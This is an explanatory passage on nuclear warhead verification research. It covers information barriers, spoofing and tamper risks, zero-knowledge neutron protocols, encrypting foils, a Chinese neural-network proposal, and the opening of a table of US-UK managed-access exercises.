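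The team then tested the barrier on plutonium in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that the team had measured samples of hundreds of grams with a range of isotope ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The team later changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards. It used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an item under laboratory conditions.

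Those error rates are a poor guide to how the barrier would perform in an inspection. The team knew what each laboratory sample contained, but an inspector would not, and a host that wanted to cheat could choose the item most likely to fool the equipment. Norway and the United Kingdom said the remaining challenge was interpreting results from unknown items, and stressed that their barrier was a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, says the barrier's purpose was to understand how to build and maintain joint confidence in verification equipment.

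The algorithm also had technical weaknesses. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reran it on the project's measurements of plutonium samples. Their preliminary results showed discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks, and they concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Both faults matter because the plutonium-240 peak is small and close to its neighbours. Assigning too many counts to that peak lowers the calculated ratio, so a genuine item may fail, while assigning too few may let an item with the wrong plutonium pass. Syed, Husviet and colleagues also applied the algorithm to used reactor fuel in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*.

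Reistad and colleagues also looked at spoofing, in which the host adds other radioactive sources to distort the result. According to Anderson and colleagues, AWE has considered similar tricks in Britain's national programme. A host might add a large amount of plutonium-238, or choose isotopes that are not fissile but partly imitate the radiation of fissile material. AWE answered that no added isotope can match both the energies and the half-life of the real material. An inspector might therefore measure the item again much later to see whether any peaks had faded too quickly. But barriers that erase all their data after every measurement can't make this comparison, so the designers would have to let the barrier store something from the first measurement.

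Even a perfect reading of the isotope ratio would not prove that an item was a nuclear weapon. NORSAR concluded that a barrier of this type could show only that the item's measured attributes were consistent with one. The 2009 team hoped to add a test of mass, but the inspectors could not use one unless the host first declared something about the mass.

### Why the trust problem moves to the box

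Kowitt and colleagues observe that an information barrier shifts the problem of verification from the warhead to the barrier itself. The inspector no longer has to trust the host's statement about the warhead, but must still trust the barrier's light.

Glaser said in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection site "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Anderson and colleagues call this an "over-ride" of the signal to the inspector. The inspector can easily catch a crude override by putting a harmless source of the wrong kind in front of the detector and seeing whether the light still turns green. A better override could stay inactive until a radio signal, a certain date or an unusual sequence of button presses triggered it, and the machine would behave perfectly in every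 test before then.

Anderson and colleagues say the host's fears include hidden sensors that would collect data inside the plant and electronics that would bypass the part of the barrier that withholds information. Some of the damage from a leak would be permanent because the host could not take back a warhead design, whereas an inspector who discovers a rigged light can demand another inspection.

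An information barrier has to protect classified information and assure the monitoring party at the same time. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) states that a measurement system that does only the first is not useful. By then, researchers had thoroughly studied each requirement separately, but not systems that had to meet both.

Each side would rather supply the equipment itself. The host's practical argument is that the device will operate close to explosives and nuclear material, so it must meet the plant's safety rules. In the 2009 exercise the host supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements. Anderson and colleagues describe a compromise in which each party checks the equipment in turn, perhaps with agreed test data, and the host then gets it back under a chain of custody that would reveal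 later tampering.

### Designing a machine that others can check

These checks are easier if the designers plan for them from the start, and Geelhood (2001) set out guidelines for doing so. The hardware should be laid out so that people can easily examine it, with identical modules wherever possible and any unused parts disabled. The operating system should be minimal or absent. The inspector should receive the commented source code, build instructions and a copy of the compiler, which translates source code into the binary instructions that a machine runs.

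An inspector could read every line of the source code, find nothing wrong, and still receive altered software if the compiler had added something. Britain and Norway therefore wrote their software in two languages to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions perform the same mathematical analysis. One is in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but which needs a compiler. The other is in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to the binary instructions, so a simpler program can translate it.

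According to Anderson and colleagues, AWE favoured simple, purpose-built software that both sides could inspect and, preferably, prove mathematically to be correct. It also worked with Aberdeen University on a barrier based on an artificial neural network, which learns from examples how to classify a spectrum. But the network's behaviour depends on many learned numbers, so it is hard to satisfy an inspector who wants to check the program line by line.

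Joint design has a clear advantage over exchanging finished machines, because each side knows what every part is for and can recognise one that should not be there. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend agreeing on a full specification, covering the data to collect, the analysis to perform, and all hardware and software. However, a shared specification does not guarantee that the finished machine matches it. The two countries also note that the equipment has to remain trustworthy after the checks. Authenticating a device to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping it under a chain of custody is elaborate and slow.

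### Building ten copies and destroying eight

Taking a machine apart can show whether it matches its design, but nobody would want to use it afterwards. The two sides can instead make several copies and choose at random which ones to destroy. Britain and Norway tried a small version of this with tamper-evident seals in 2010. The inspectors randomly picked two sets of seals from a selection the host offered. They took one set away for destructive analysis and left the other for use on the container, in a clear plastic bag that the host carried and the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. NORSAR reports that the selection worked but that both sides lost sight of the seals at some point before using them. One such lapse would be enough for a dishonest host to substitute rigged seals.

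Kowitt and colleagues describe a stricter rule for measurement equipment, which they take from Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). The inspector supplies *n* copies of the equipment. The host takes apart *n* − 2 of them to look for anything not in the agreed design, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably.

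Suppose the inspector has rigged two copies out of ten and the host chooses at random which eight to destroy. The number of possible pairs of survivors is 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45, and only one of those pairs consists of both rigged copies. The chance that both survive is therefore:

2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)] = 2 ÷ 90 ≈ 2.2 percent

Kowitt and colleagues give this formula as the limit on the chance that tampering goes undetected. It applies if cheating requires both surviving copies to be rigged. This could be true of falsifying a result, because an untampered copy would disagree with a rigged one when both measured the same item. But a hidden transmitter needs only one rigged copy to work. If the inspector rigs one of the ten copies, the chance that the host spares it is 2 ÷ *n*, or 20 percent. The two sides would then use it for about half the measurements, and one leaked measurement might be enough.

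| Copies supplied | Copies destroyed | Two rigged copies both survive | One rigged copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 8 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 98 | 0.02% | 2% |

To cut the chance of a hidden transmitter to 2 percent, a host would therefore have to ask for 100 copies instead of ten. This might be affordable for a small circuit board but not for a neutron generator. Even with ten copies, however, there is an 80 percent chance that the host will destroy the rigged copy and perhaps expose the attempt, which may be enough to deter the inspector.

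The rule mainly protects the host. An inspector that built all the copies has no reason to suspect a hidden switch in them until the host takes possession of them. After that, the inspector has to rely on seals and the chain of custody. If the host built the copies, the inspector would be the one to destroy them.

These probabilities also assume that the host will recognise a rigged copy when it takes one apart, which depends on how easily people can understand what they find inside. If the host is unlikely to recognise one, the inspector can rig every copy. Suppose the host dismantles eight rigged copies and has a 50 percent chance of spotting the alteration in each, independently of the others. It would miss all eight about 0.4 percent of the time. If the chance for each copy were only 10 percent, it would miss all eight about 43 percent of the time.

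### Old chips and fewer parts

Modern chips are difficult to check for hidden switches. Kowitt and colleagues note that the chips in an information barrier are likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, much smaller than X-ray imaging can resolve. An extra circuit among them could act as a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blame this difficulty for the lack of a widely accepted system after almost thirty years of research. Several teams had built prototypes, but it was hard to show that these contained no hidden switches or side channels (unintended routes by which information escapes).

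Kütt and Glaser suggest using old electronics instead, specifically the 6502, a 1970s processor that later ran home computers and arcade games. *Vintage Computing for Trusted Radiation Measurements*, a talk on the same idea, proposes the Apple IIe, a home computer of the 1980s. The 6502 is much simpler than a modern processor, and its age is also an advantage. Glaser (2018) argues in *Hardware Security at the Limit* that the engineers who designed this hardware never imagined it would one day measure warheads, so they had no reason to build in a back door for that purpose. He would store sensitive data only on punched cards, like those proposed for templates.

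The argument about age applies to the original design, not to every chip an inspector might receive today. A state could make a modified chip now and label it as old, so the two sides would still need to check where their chips came from. Kowitt and colleagues add that old computers reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because someone still has to authenticate the software they run and anything stored on them.

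Modern equipment also allows a simpler design. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes the IBX, a template system with as few components as possible. Its designers wanted a cheap platform on which different groups could build prototypes and compare results. They did not intend it for inspections of classified items.

### A barrier with no software

In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, removed the computer altogether. Their barrier is an analog circuit, which works directly with changing voltages instead of converting them into numbers for a processor.

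The circuit measures how neutrons pass through an item. A generator fires short pulses of neutrons at the item, and a detector about two metres from the source records those that get through. Faster neutrons arrive first, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, so if the item contains a lot of it, fewer neutrons reach the detector about 56 microseconds after the pulse.

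Earlier versions of this method recorded every neutron's arrival time, which produced a full spectrum. The new circuit counts neutrons in only two time windows. The first, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covers the uranium-235 absorption. The second runs from 95 to 105 microseconds, where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs especially strongly. This second window guards against a host that replaces the uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons of every energy. Such a material would lower both counts, so the team divides the rate in the first window by the rate in the second.

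The timing works without a computer. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a constant rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. Two comparators, circuits that switch when a voltage reaches a set level, mark the start and end of the window. A transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground outside the window. During the window, the signal goes to a stage that picks out neutrons by the size of their pulses, then to a counter that displays the total in binary on a row of small lights. The operator times each measurement with a stopwatch.

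The circuit has about 500 parts, mostly common resistors, capacitors and transistors about a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray them, test them individually or cut them open. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal from the detector, so the host can concentrate on those when it looks for leaks. The other parts handle only on-off signals and totals. The circuit never records a spectrum, so it also avoids the problem of erasing one.

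The team tested the circuit on a thin foil of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine item, and a plate of depleted uranium, which stood in for a hoax. One day's measurements were:

| Target | Neutrons at 54–58 µs | Neutrons at 95–105 µs | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 2,321 in 4,424 seconds | 3,713 in 2,645 seconds | 0.374 |
| Depleted uranium | 1,383 in 2,207 seconds | 2,918 in 2,243 seconds | 0.482 |

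Combining the enriched uranium results from two days gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008, compared with 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium. The difference is about six standard deviations, so it is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. A conventional digital system gave similar ratios, 0.362 for enriched uranium and 0.489 for depleted uranium.

This result leaves out a third day, when the neutron generator's output was unstable. The raw ratios that day were about 0.39 for enriched uranium and 0.453 for depleted uranium. The team used a digital instrument that measured the total neutron rate to correct them to 0.382 and 0.465. By the same calculation, the corrected ratios differ by about 3.6 standard deviations, which is still clear but weaker. Kowitt and colleagues expect that a second analog channel, counting in both windows at once, would remove the problem.

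The test was also easy because the two targets were flat and had very different levels of enrichment. A more careful hoax would have a ratio closer to the genuine one. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the measuring time, so if the difference between the ratios were a third as large, the team would have to measure for about nine times as long to be equally confident. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on hoaxes that copy a warhead's materials but not its shape. The analog design is also less flexible than a digital one, because changing the windows means physically adjusting the circuit.

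Kowitt and colleagues say their results show that their circuit would be much easier to authenticate than a digital system. The number and size of the parts make this plausible, but they did not test it by having one team hide an alteration in the circuit and another team look for it. They acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping, and they have not worked out a certification procedure. Their argument also covers only the circuit board. The detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron generator would all need checking, since a host could try to rig any of them.

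The analog barrier also shows the inspector the counts in both windows, not just a yes or no. The ratio between the counts falls steadily as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam increases, so without a safeguard the inspector could use it to learn something about the warhead. The team therefore placed strips of uranium enriched to 19.8 percent in the beam to represent a foil of undisclosed thickness, which would prevent an inspector from working back from the counts to the item.

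## Zero-knowledge protocols for warheads

An information barrier records secret data and then hides them, so both sides must trust the barrier. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) uses an idea from cryptography to propose comparing warheads with equipment that never records the secret data.

### Proving a claim and revealing nothing else

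The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Such a proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed these proofs for digital data, and some researchers now apply them to AI models, but the principle also works with physical objects such as marbles.

Suppose Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each, and she wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing it. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. If the cups had held 80 marbles each, Alice would have put 20 in each bucket and Bob would still have counted 100, so he learns nothing about the number.

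If Alice is lying and the cups hold 30 and 20 marbles, her best trick is to put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other, so that each bucket totals 100 with the right cup. But half the time Bob will pair the cups and buckets the other way and find 110 and 90. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues use a version of this example in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop.

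Cryptographers require that an honest prover almost always succeed (completeness), that a dishonest one almost always fail (soundness), and that the proof reveal nothing beyond the claim. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser define a proof as perfectly zero-knowledge if the inspector's observations have the same probability distribution whatever the secret is. Two warheads built from the same blueprint always differ slightly, so a proof about real warheads can only meet a weaker standard, under which the distributions are too similar for anyone to tell apart.

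By this definition, an information barrier that both sides trusted completely would also be a zero-knowledge proof, since it shows only a green or red light. Philippe, Barak and Glaser write that an information barrier gives a very simple answer but needs a complicated machine. Their own approach uses simple detectors but shows the inspector hundreds of numbers, so the host must be sure that those numbers reveal nothing secret.

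### How the warhead protocol works

The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) at an item in its container, and an array of detectors on the far side counts how many get through at each point. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an X-ray-like image that no host would let an inspector see.

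The detectors serve as the buckets. Glaser, Barak and Goldston chose bubble detectors, tubes of clear gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet boils and leaves a bubble that can be counted later. The tubes contain no electronics in which someone could hide a switch or a transmitter. Bubbles from separate exposures add up, so a detector that holds 3,000 bubbles and gains 2,000 will hold 5,000, and nobody should be able to tell the old bubbles from the new ones.

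Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure in 2013, and Philippe and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, later refined it. In outline:

1. The two sides agree on a number, Nmax, which is the count a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
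2. The host measures its own warheads in private to learn how many neutrons reach each detector position.
3. The host then exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference between Nmax and the expected count. Together the detectors now hold a negative of the warhead's image. The host prepares one set for each item and covers the tubes so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.
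4. The inspector chooses an angle from which to measure the items, and the host brings out the sets for that angle.
5. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference item and which on the test item.
6. The host irradiates both items while each side monitors the neutron dose with its own instrument.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. If both items match their negatives, every detector holds about Nmax and the image is flat.

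The inspector can take some of the detectors home beforehand to check them. After the measurement, the inspector can have some used detectors pressurized, which turns the bubbles back into droplets, and then expose them again to confirm that they work.

A host with a hoax item has two options. It can prepare both negatives from the genuine reference item, in which case the hoax will not match. Or it can prepare one negative to match the hoax, and then the inspector's random choice puts it on the wrong item half the time. The host's chance of surviving *n* rounds is therefore:

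(1/2)ⁿ, or 1/32 ≈ 3 percent after five rounds

This assumes that the inspector always notices a mismatch. If the inspector missed one mismatch in ten, the host would pass each round 55 percent of the time, and five rounds in a row about 5 percent of the time.

Inspectors can reduce the number of rounds by testing many items together. If the host presents 25 items and a reference item, with 26 sets of detectors, and one item is a hoax, the negative made for the hoax has a 1 in 26 chance of being paired with it. Philippe, Barak and Glaser therefore put the chance of catching the host at 96 percent. Philippe and colleagues found that a cheating host does best by faking either one test item or all of them. With ten items including the reference, a host that fakes five escapes in only one of 252 possible arrangements. A host that fakes all nine test items escapes if the single genuine negative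 is paired with the reference item, a 1 in 10 chance. If the inspector also misses a tenth of the mismatches, such a host's chance of escaping is about 19 percent, which the inspector can lower by testing again.

### Why the total reveals nothing

Like gamma-ray counts, neutron counts vary at random. They follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the typical error) equals the average. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, and its average is the sum of the two averages.

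Suppose Nmax is 5,000, a value that Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, used in simulations. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through 2,000 neutrons on average, so the host preloads 3,000. At another, it lets through 4,000 and the host preloads 1,000. (For simplicity, each neutron here makes one bubble.) The totals are:

- at the thick position, Poisson(3,000) + Poisson(2,000) = Poisson(5,000)
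- at the thin position, Poisson(1,000) + Poisson(4,000) = Poisson(5,000)

Both totals average 5,000 with a typical error of √5,000, or about 71. The inspector could have generated the same numbers on a computer without visiting the site.

The preload must be random too. If the host put exactly 3,000 bubbles in one detector and exactly 1,000 in the other, both counts would still average 5,000, but they would typically vary by √2,000 ≈ 45 and √4,000 ≈ 63. After enough measurements, the inspector could work out from this variation how much each part of the warhead lets through. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons, so that it varies randomly in the right way.

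If the item is a hoax, the expected total changes by Nmax times the change in the fraction of neutrons that get through. A shift of three typical errors is 212 counts, or 4.2 percent of Nmax. An inspector couldn't reject an item on the basis of one such reading. Glaser and colleagues simulated an array of 367 detectors, and in an array that size chance alone would produce about one such reading even for a genuine item.

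Larger changes are easy to see. According to Philippe and colleagues, 2.54 centimetres of steel stops 44 percent of 14-MeV neutrons, and the same thickness of aluminium stops 27 percent. Replacing that much steel with aluminium in an otherwise empty path would raise the total from 5,000 counts to about 5,850, or 12 typical errors. But if other material in the path let through only a fifth of the neutrons, the same swap would add about 170 counts, or 2.4 typical errors.

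Adding the counts from neighbouring detectors can reveal a shift too small to notice in any one of them. If each of 16 adjacent detectors read one typical error too high, none would look suspicious alone, but their combined count would be about 1,130 too high, four times its expected error of 283.

Glaser and colleagues simulated tests on the British Test Object, a set of concentric shells with 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. Replacing all the tungsten with lead was easy to detect even with an Nmax of 1,000. Their threshold wrongly failed 5 percent of genuine items, which would be tested again, and with 60 to 65 detectors it passed fewer than 1 percent of the hoaxes. A small, local swap is much harder to detect. The INMM paper estimates that replacing 7 percent of the tungsten with lead might require an Nmax of 32,000 for a 95 percent chance of detection. The paper calls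 this estimate conservative because it leaves out extra detectors beside the item, which would count scattered neutrons and those released by fission.

The side detectors would help tell isotopes apart. According to the INMM paper, replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 would roughly halve the rate at which 14-MeV neutrons cause fission, so fewer fission neutrons would reach these detectors. Glaser and Goldston also simulated a beam of about 0.3 MeV, with detectors that ignored neutrons below 0.5 MeV and so counted mainly fission neutrons. They compared two plutonium balls eight centimetres across, one with 93.7 percent plutonium-239 and one with 81.2 percent. The genuine ball produced about 1,540 bubbles in each detector, and the researchers hid this figure by setting Nmax at 10,000. This made the measurement less precise, because a count of 10,000 has a typical error of 100, compared with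 39 for a count of 1,540. An inspector who could see the raw data would need far fewer neutrons to detect the same difference.

### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of five-centimetre steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. Seven bubble detectors were placed in a row about 110 centimetres from a 14-MeV neutron source. The team preloaded the detectors with the negative of the reference pattern, irradiated each item for about four minutes, and added up ten runs to reach an Nmax of 1,191.

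The researchers combined the seven readings into one score by dividing each reading's squared difference from Nmax by its expected variance and adding the results. A genuine item should score about 7.

| Item tested | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
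| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last result is the most informative about how a careful cheater could avoid detection. The team had swapped a whole cube, but this changed the number of transmitted neutrons only slightly, and the swap would have passed at a threshold of 1 percent. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

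Higher counts would help but take longer to collect. Overlapping bubbles hide one another in photographs, so the team kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles. With the same source and detectors, an Nmax of 32,000 would require about 270 exposures, or 18 hours in the beam for one item at one angle. Better detectors could shorten that time. The INMM paper also considers pieces of metal, such as zirconium, that become radioactive when neutrons hit them and can record many more counts.

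The experiment also fell slightly short of zero knowledge. The team had estimated the reference image and each detector's sensitivity from a limited number of measurements, so its negatives contained extra errors. The expected error for a genuine item was therefore between 49 and 60 counts rather than the ideal 35, and it was larger where the item let more neutrons through. An inspector who saw many genuine items could in principle use that difference to learn about their design. Philippe and colleagues said the host could make this leak as small as it liked by measuring its reference image for longer.

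The test used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed the unresolved questions: how to obtain and confirm the target warhead, how to manage the preloaded detectors so that both sides trust them, and whether anyone can safely fire neutrons at a real warhead.

### Where information could still leak

Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the 2014 proposal in September of that year. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes the conclusions of a panel with experience in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control. The panel considered the method a form of template matching with a useful new role for the inspector, and not exactly a zero-knowledge protocol in the cryptographic sense.

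Their main reason was that the protocol needs a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, a requirement the panel saw no way to avoid. The protocol shows that the items match each other, but as Marleau and colleagues point out, they could all be identical empty containers. Glaser and colleagues would pick the reference warhead at random from a deployment site, with the same risk of a swap as in any other template method. The panel suggested also using the protocol to check that several warheads chosen this way match one another.

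The panel also pointed out that a digital zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because a record of it could be forged. This is a disadvantage in arms control, where both states may want to convince other governments that they have not colluded.

The zero-knowledge claim depends on accurate work. If the item sits slightly to one side of the position the host assumed, every internal edge will appear as a line of high counts beside a line of low ones. An error too small to see in one measurement may become visible after many. Suppose misalignment shifts a detector's count of 5,000 by 14, a fifth of the count's typical error. No single inspection would reveal this, but after 400 inspections with the same misalignment, the average would be off by four times its own typical error.

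An error in the neutron dose has a similar effect. If the generator delivers 1 percent too few neutrons, a position where the warhead should let through 4,000 loses 40 counts, and one where it should let through 1,000 loses 10. The totals then average 4,960 and 4,990. That difference would be too small to detect in a single measurement, but in an average of 100 it would be three times the typical error. In the worst case, the generator fails to start and the detectors show the entire negative.

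*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) described a design that would have handled a failed generator better. The host would set each pair of detectors to the same random number from 0 to 7. The detectors would then count like an eight-hour clock, so a start of 5 plus a reading of 4 would give 1. Each final number would be random, and only the difference between the two detectors would be informative. If the generator failed, the inspector would see matching random numbers. However, the design needed a detector that kept only a few digits of its count, and the researchers described this detector as hypothetical. Their 2013 version used bubble detectors, which already existed.

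Both Glaser and colleagues and Marleau and colleagues suggest that the two sides could limit what a misaligned item reveals by mixing up the detectors before the inspector sees them. The inspector would still learn that some counts were wrong, but not where in the image they belonged. However, mixing makes some hoaxes harder to detect. In the earlier example, 16 neighbouring detectors that were each off by one typical error stood out clearly when added together. Once mixed with the other 351, they would raise the overall score by 16, less than its normal variation of about 27.

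A host's mistake could be costlier than a small misalignment. If its staff put a detector in the wrong place, the inspector would see part of the secret image before anyone noticed. Glaser and Goldston proposed two safeguards:

- *Data commitment.* After the measurement, the two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host checks the detectors in private, and if they reveal nothing, it releases them. The inspector then compares them with the photographs to make sure that the host hasn't altered them.
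- *Data splitting.* The two sides divide the detectors. The host examines its own share in private and lets the inspector read the rest only if that share reveals nothing.

Both safeguards give the host a veto. Marleau and colleagues warn that letting the host withhold results would weaken the benefit of the inspector's random choice. A cheating host could claim a mistake whenever the inspector paired the detectors the wrong way, then try again. It would need about ten attempts on average to pass five rounds. An honest, competent host would rarely need to cancel a round, so the two sides could agree on a maximum number of vetoes and treat any more as a failed inspection. With a limit of one veto, a cheating host would pass five rounds about 11 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent with no vetoes.

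Inspectors also need evidence that the equipment can reject a fake, but a true mismatch exposes part of the negative. The panel suggested that inspectors might bring their own object that ought to fail, but didn't explain how they could see the result safely. Philippe and colleagues propose re-exposing the used detectors to check that the tubes still respond to neutrons, and the dose monitors show that the generator ran. These checks remove much of the need for a test with a fake, although neither proves that the system would catch a particular kind of hoax.

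A cheating host also loses the protocol's protection. Glaser told Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, that a host might get away with cheating once, but would fail over time and reveal its secret to the inspector. How strongly this deters cheating depends on the fake, because a mismatch shows the difference between it and the genuine item. A fake that differs in only one small region would expose little.

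Marleau and colleagues considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the most important parts of the proposal. It gives the inspector a role in a measurement the host otherwise controls, and it works with any detector sensitive enough to tell the items apart.

### Encrypting foils

Another approach hides the secret before the neutrons reach the detector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a paper by Kemp and colleagues that introduced a physical version of a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary that nobody can reverse. The physical version uses no electronics or software. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) applied physical encryption to neutron resonances, the energies at which each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons.

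The host places a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam with the item. Neutrons have to pass through both, so the detector measures their combined thickness. If the item has three millimetres of uranium-235 in the beam's path and the foil has two, the inspector measures five millimetres, which could equally be four plus one or two plus three. The inspector then measures the reference item through the same foil. If the two results agree at each resonance, the items contain the same amount of each isotope in the beam's path. In a set of slides, Danagoulian calls the foil a "cryptographic reciprocal mask", which suggests a foil that is thick where the item is thin.

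In computer simulations, Hecla and Danagoulian found that the method revealed nothing about the weapon's isotopes or geometry and readily detected hoaxes. In 2019, Engel and Danagoulian showed experimentally that the method was feasible and sensitive to isotopes and geometry together. The analog circuit that Kowitt and colleagues tested in 2026 uses the same principle, with strips of enriched uranium in place of the foil.

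Because the foil encrypts the signal physically, the inspector can see the data and the detector can be electronic. But the foil must stay in place between measurements, since a host could otherwise hide a missing millimetre of uranium in the item by adding a millimetre to the foil. The inspector must never measure a known object through the foil, because subtracting the known thickness would reveal the foil's thickness and then the warhead's. A foil also hides only the isotopes it contains. Even for those isotopes, the inspector learns an upper limit on the item's thickness in the beam, which in the example is five millimetres of uranium-235. The host therefore has to make the foil thick enough for that limit to be harmless, which leaves fewer neutrons to count.

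### The Chinese neural-network protocol

All these methods need a reference item. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy object that the inspector can't be sure this item is genuine, that the item might leak secrets, and that it can confirm only warheads of its own design. They propose replacing it with a neural network.

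In one proposed design, a neutron source triggers fission in the item's uranium-235. The fission neutrons pass through a polyethylene wall ten centimetres thick with 400 holes, 60 percent of which the host fills with rods in a pattern it keeps secret. The wall scrambles the image before the neutrons reach an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The two sides would jointly train a neural network on simulated readings from genuine and fake warheads. In an inspection, the inspector would randomly choose a numbered set of rods and detectors, the host would build the wall, and the network would use the bubble counts to classify the item as genuine or fake.

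Lyu and colleagues simulated a published warhead model with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Two of their fakes, one with the enrichment reduced from 96 to 49 percent and one missing 4 kilograms of uranium, produced clearly fewer neutrons. The network was also meant to accept loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. The researchers regard this as evidence that the network does not depend on design secrets, but it also makes the method an attribute test for enough enriched uranium, which a host could pass without presenting a warhead.

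The claim of zero knowledge is doubtful too. The wall hides the item's shape, but the same share of the wall's holes is always filled, so it weakens the signal by about the same amount each time. The total count therefore still depends on the mass and enrichment of the uranium, which is how the network recognises a fake. An inspector who sees the counts could estimate both quantities. Under Philippe, Barak and Glaser's definition, a perfect zero-knowledge proof would give the same readings for any genuine warhead. One possible remedy is to run the network on data that remain encrypted, as in the 2023 paper *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

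Lyu and colleagues compare repeated inspections to a proof in which a cheat has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round, and so a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all 16. That calculation does not apply to their method. The inspector's random choice makes it harder to tamper with the rods and detectors, but it does not force the host to guess anything about the item. A fake that the network misclassifies once could well be misclassified again. The researchers report no error rates for the network, and all their results come from simulations. They say they cannot publish the design data because it is classified. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step.

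## What the US–UK and UK–Norway exercises found

Every method described so far assumes that a container is already in front of a detector. To get to that point, the host has to let inspectors into a plant that holds other secrets. It does so through managed access, which means entry under agreed limits that protect whatever the inspectors have not come to check. Afterwards, the inspectors need a chain of custody, which is unbroken evidence that the item they checked is the same item at every later stage. Without it, a host could show them a genuine warhead and later dismantle a hoax.

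Britain has tried out both in joint exercises, with the United States from 2000 and with Norway from 2007.

### Inspectors inside the weapons plants

American researchers had worked on the problem since the 1960s. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) describes a US field test from that decade, which examined whether inspectors could tell by technical means that material had come from a dismantled weapon. The testers concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about the weapon's design to be confident. They also took the risk of equipment tampering seriously.

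Britain began its own research after a defence review in 1998, in which the government said that British weapons would be part of future multilateral negotiations. It then approached the United States. A 1958 defence agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so they could work in real plants and on real warheads. In a joint report with Britain in 2015, the US National Nuclear Security Administration described four managed-access exercises:

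| Exercise | Place | Inspectors' task |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation visit, May 2002 | Burghfield, UK | Learn enough about the plant to negotiate a monitoring agreement |
| Familiarisation exercise, February 2006 | Pantex, US | Learn enough to plan how to verify the removal of 200 pits from warheads |
| "PG", September 2008 | Burghfield, UK | Keep a chain of custody during the dismantlement of two types of warhead |
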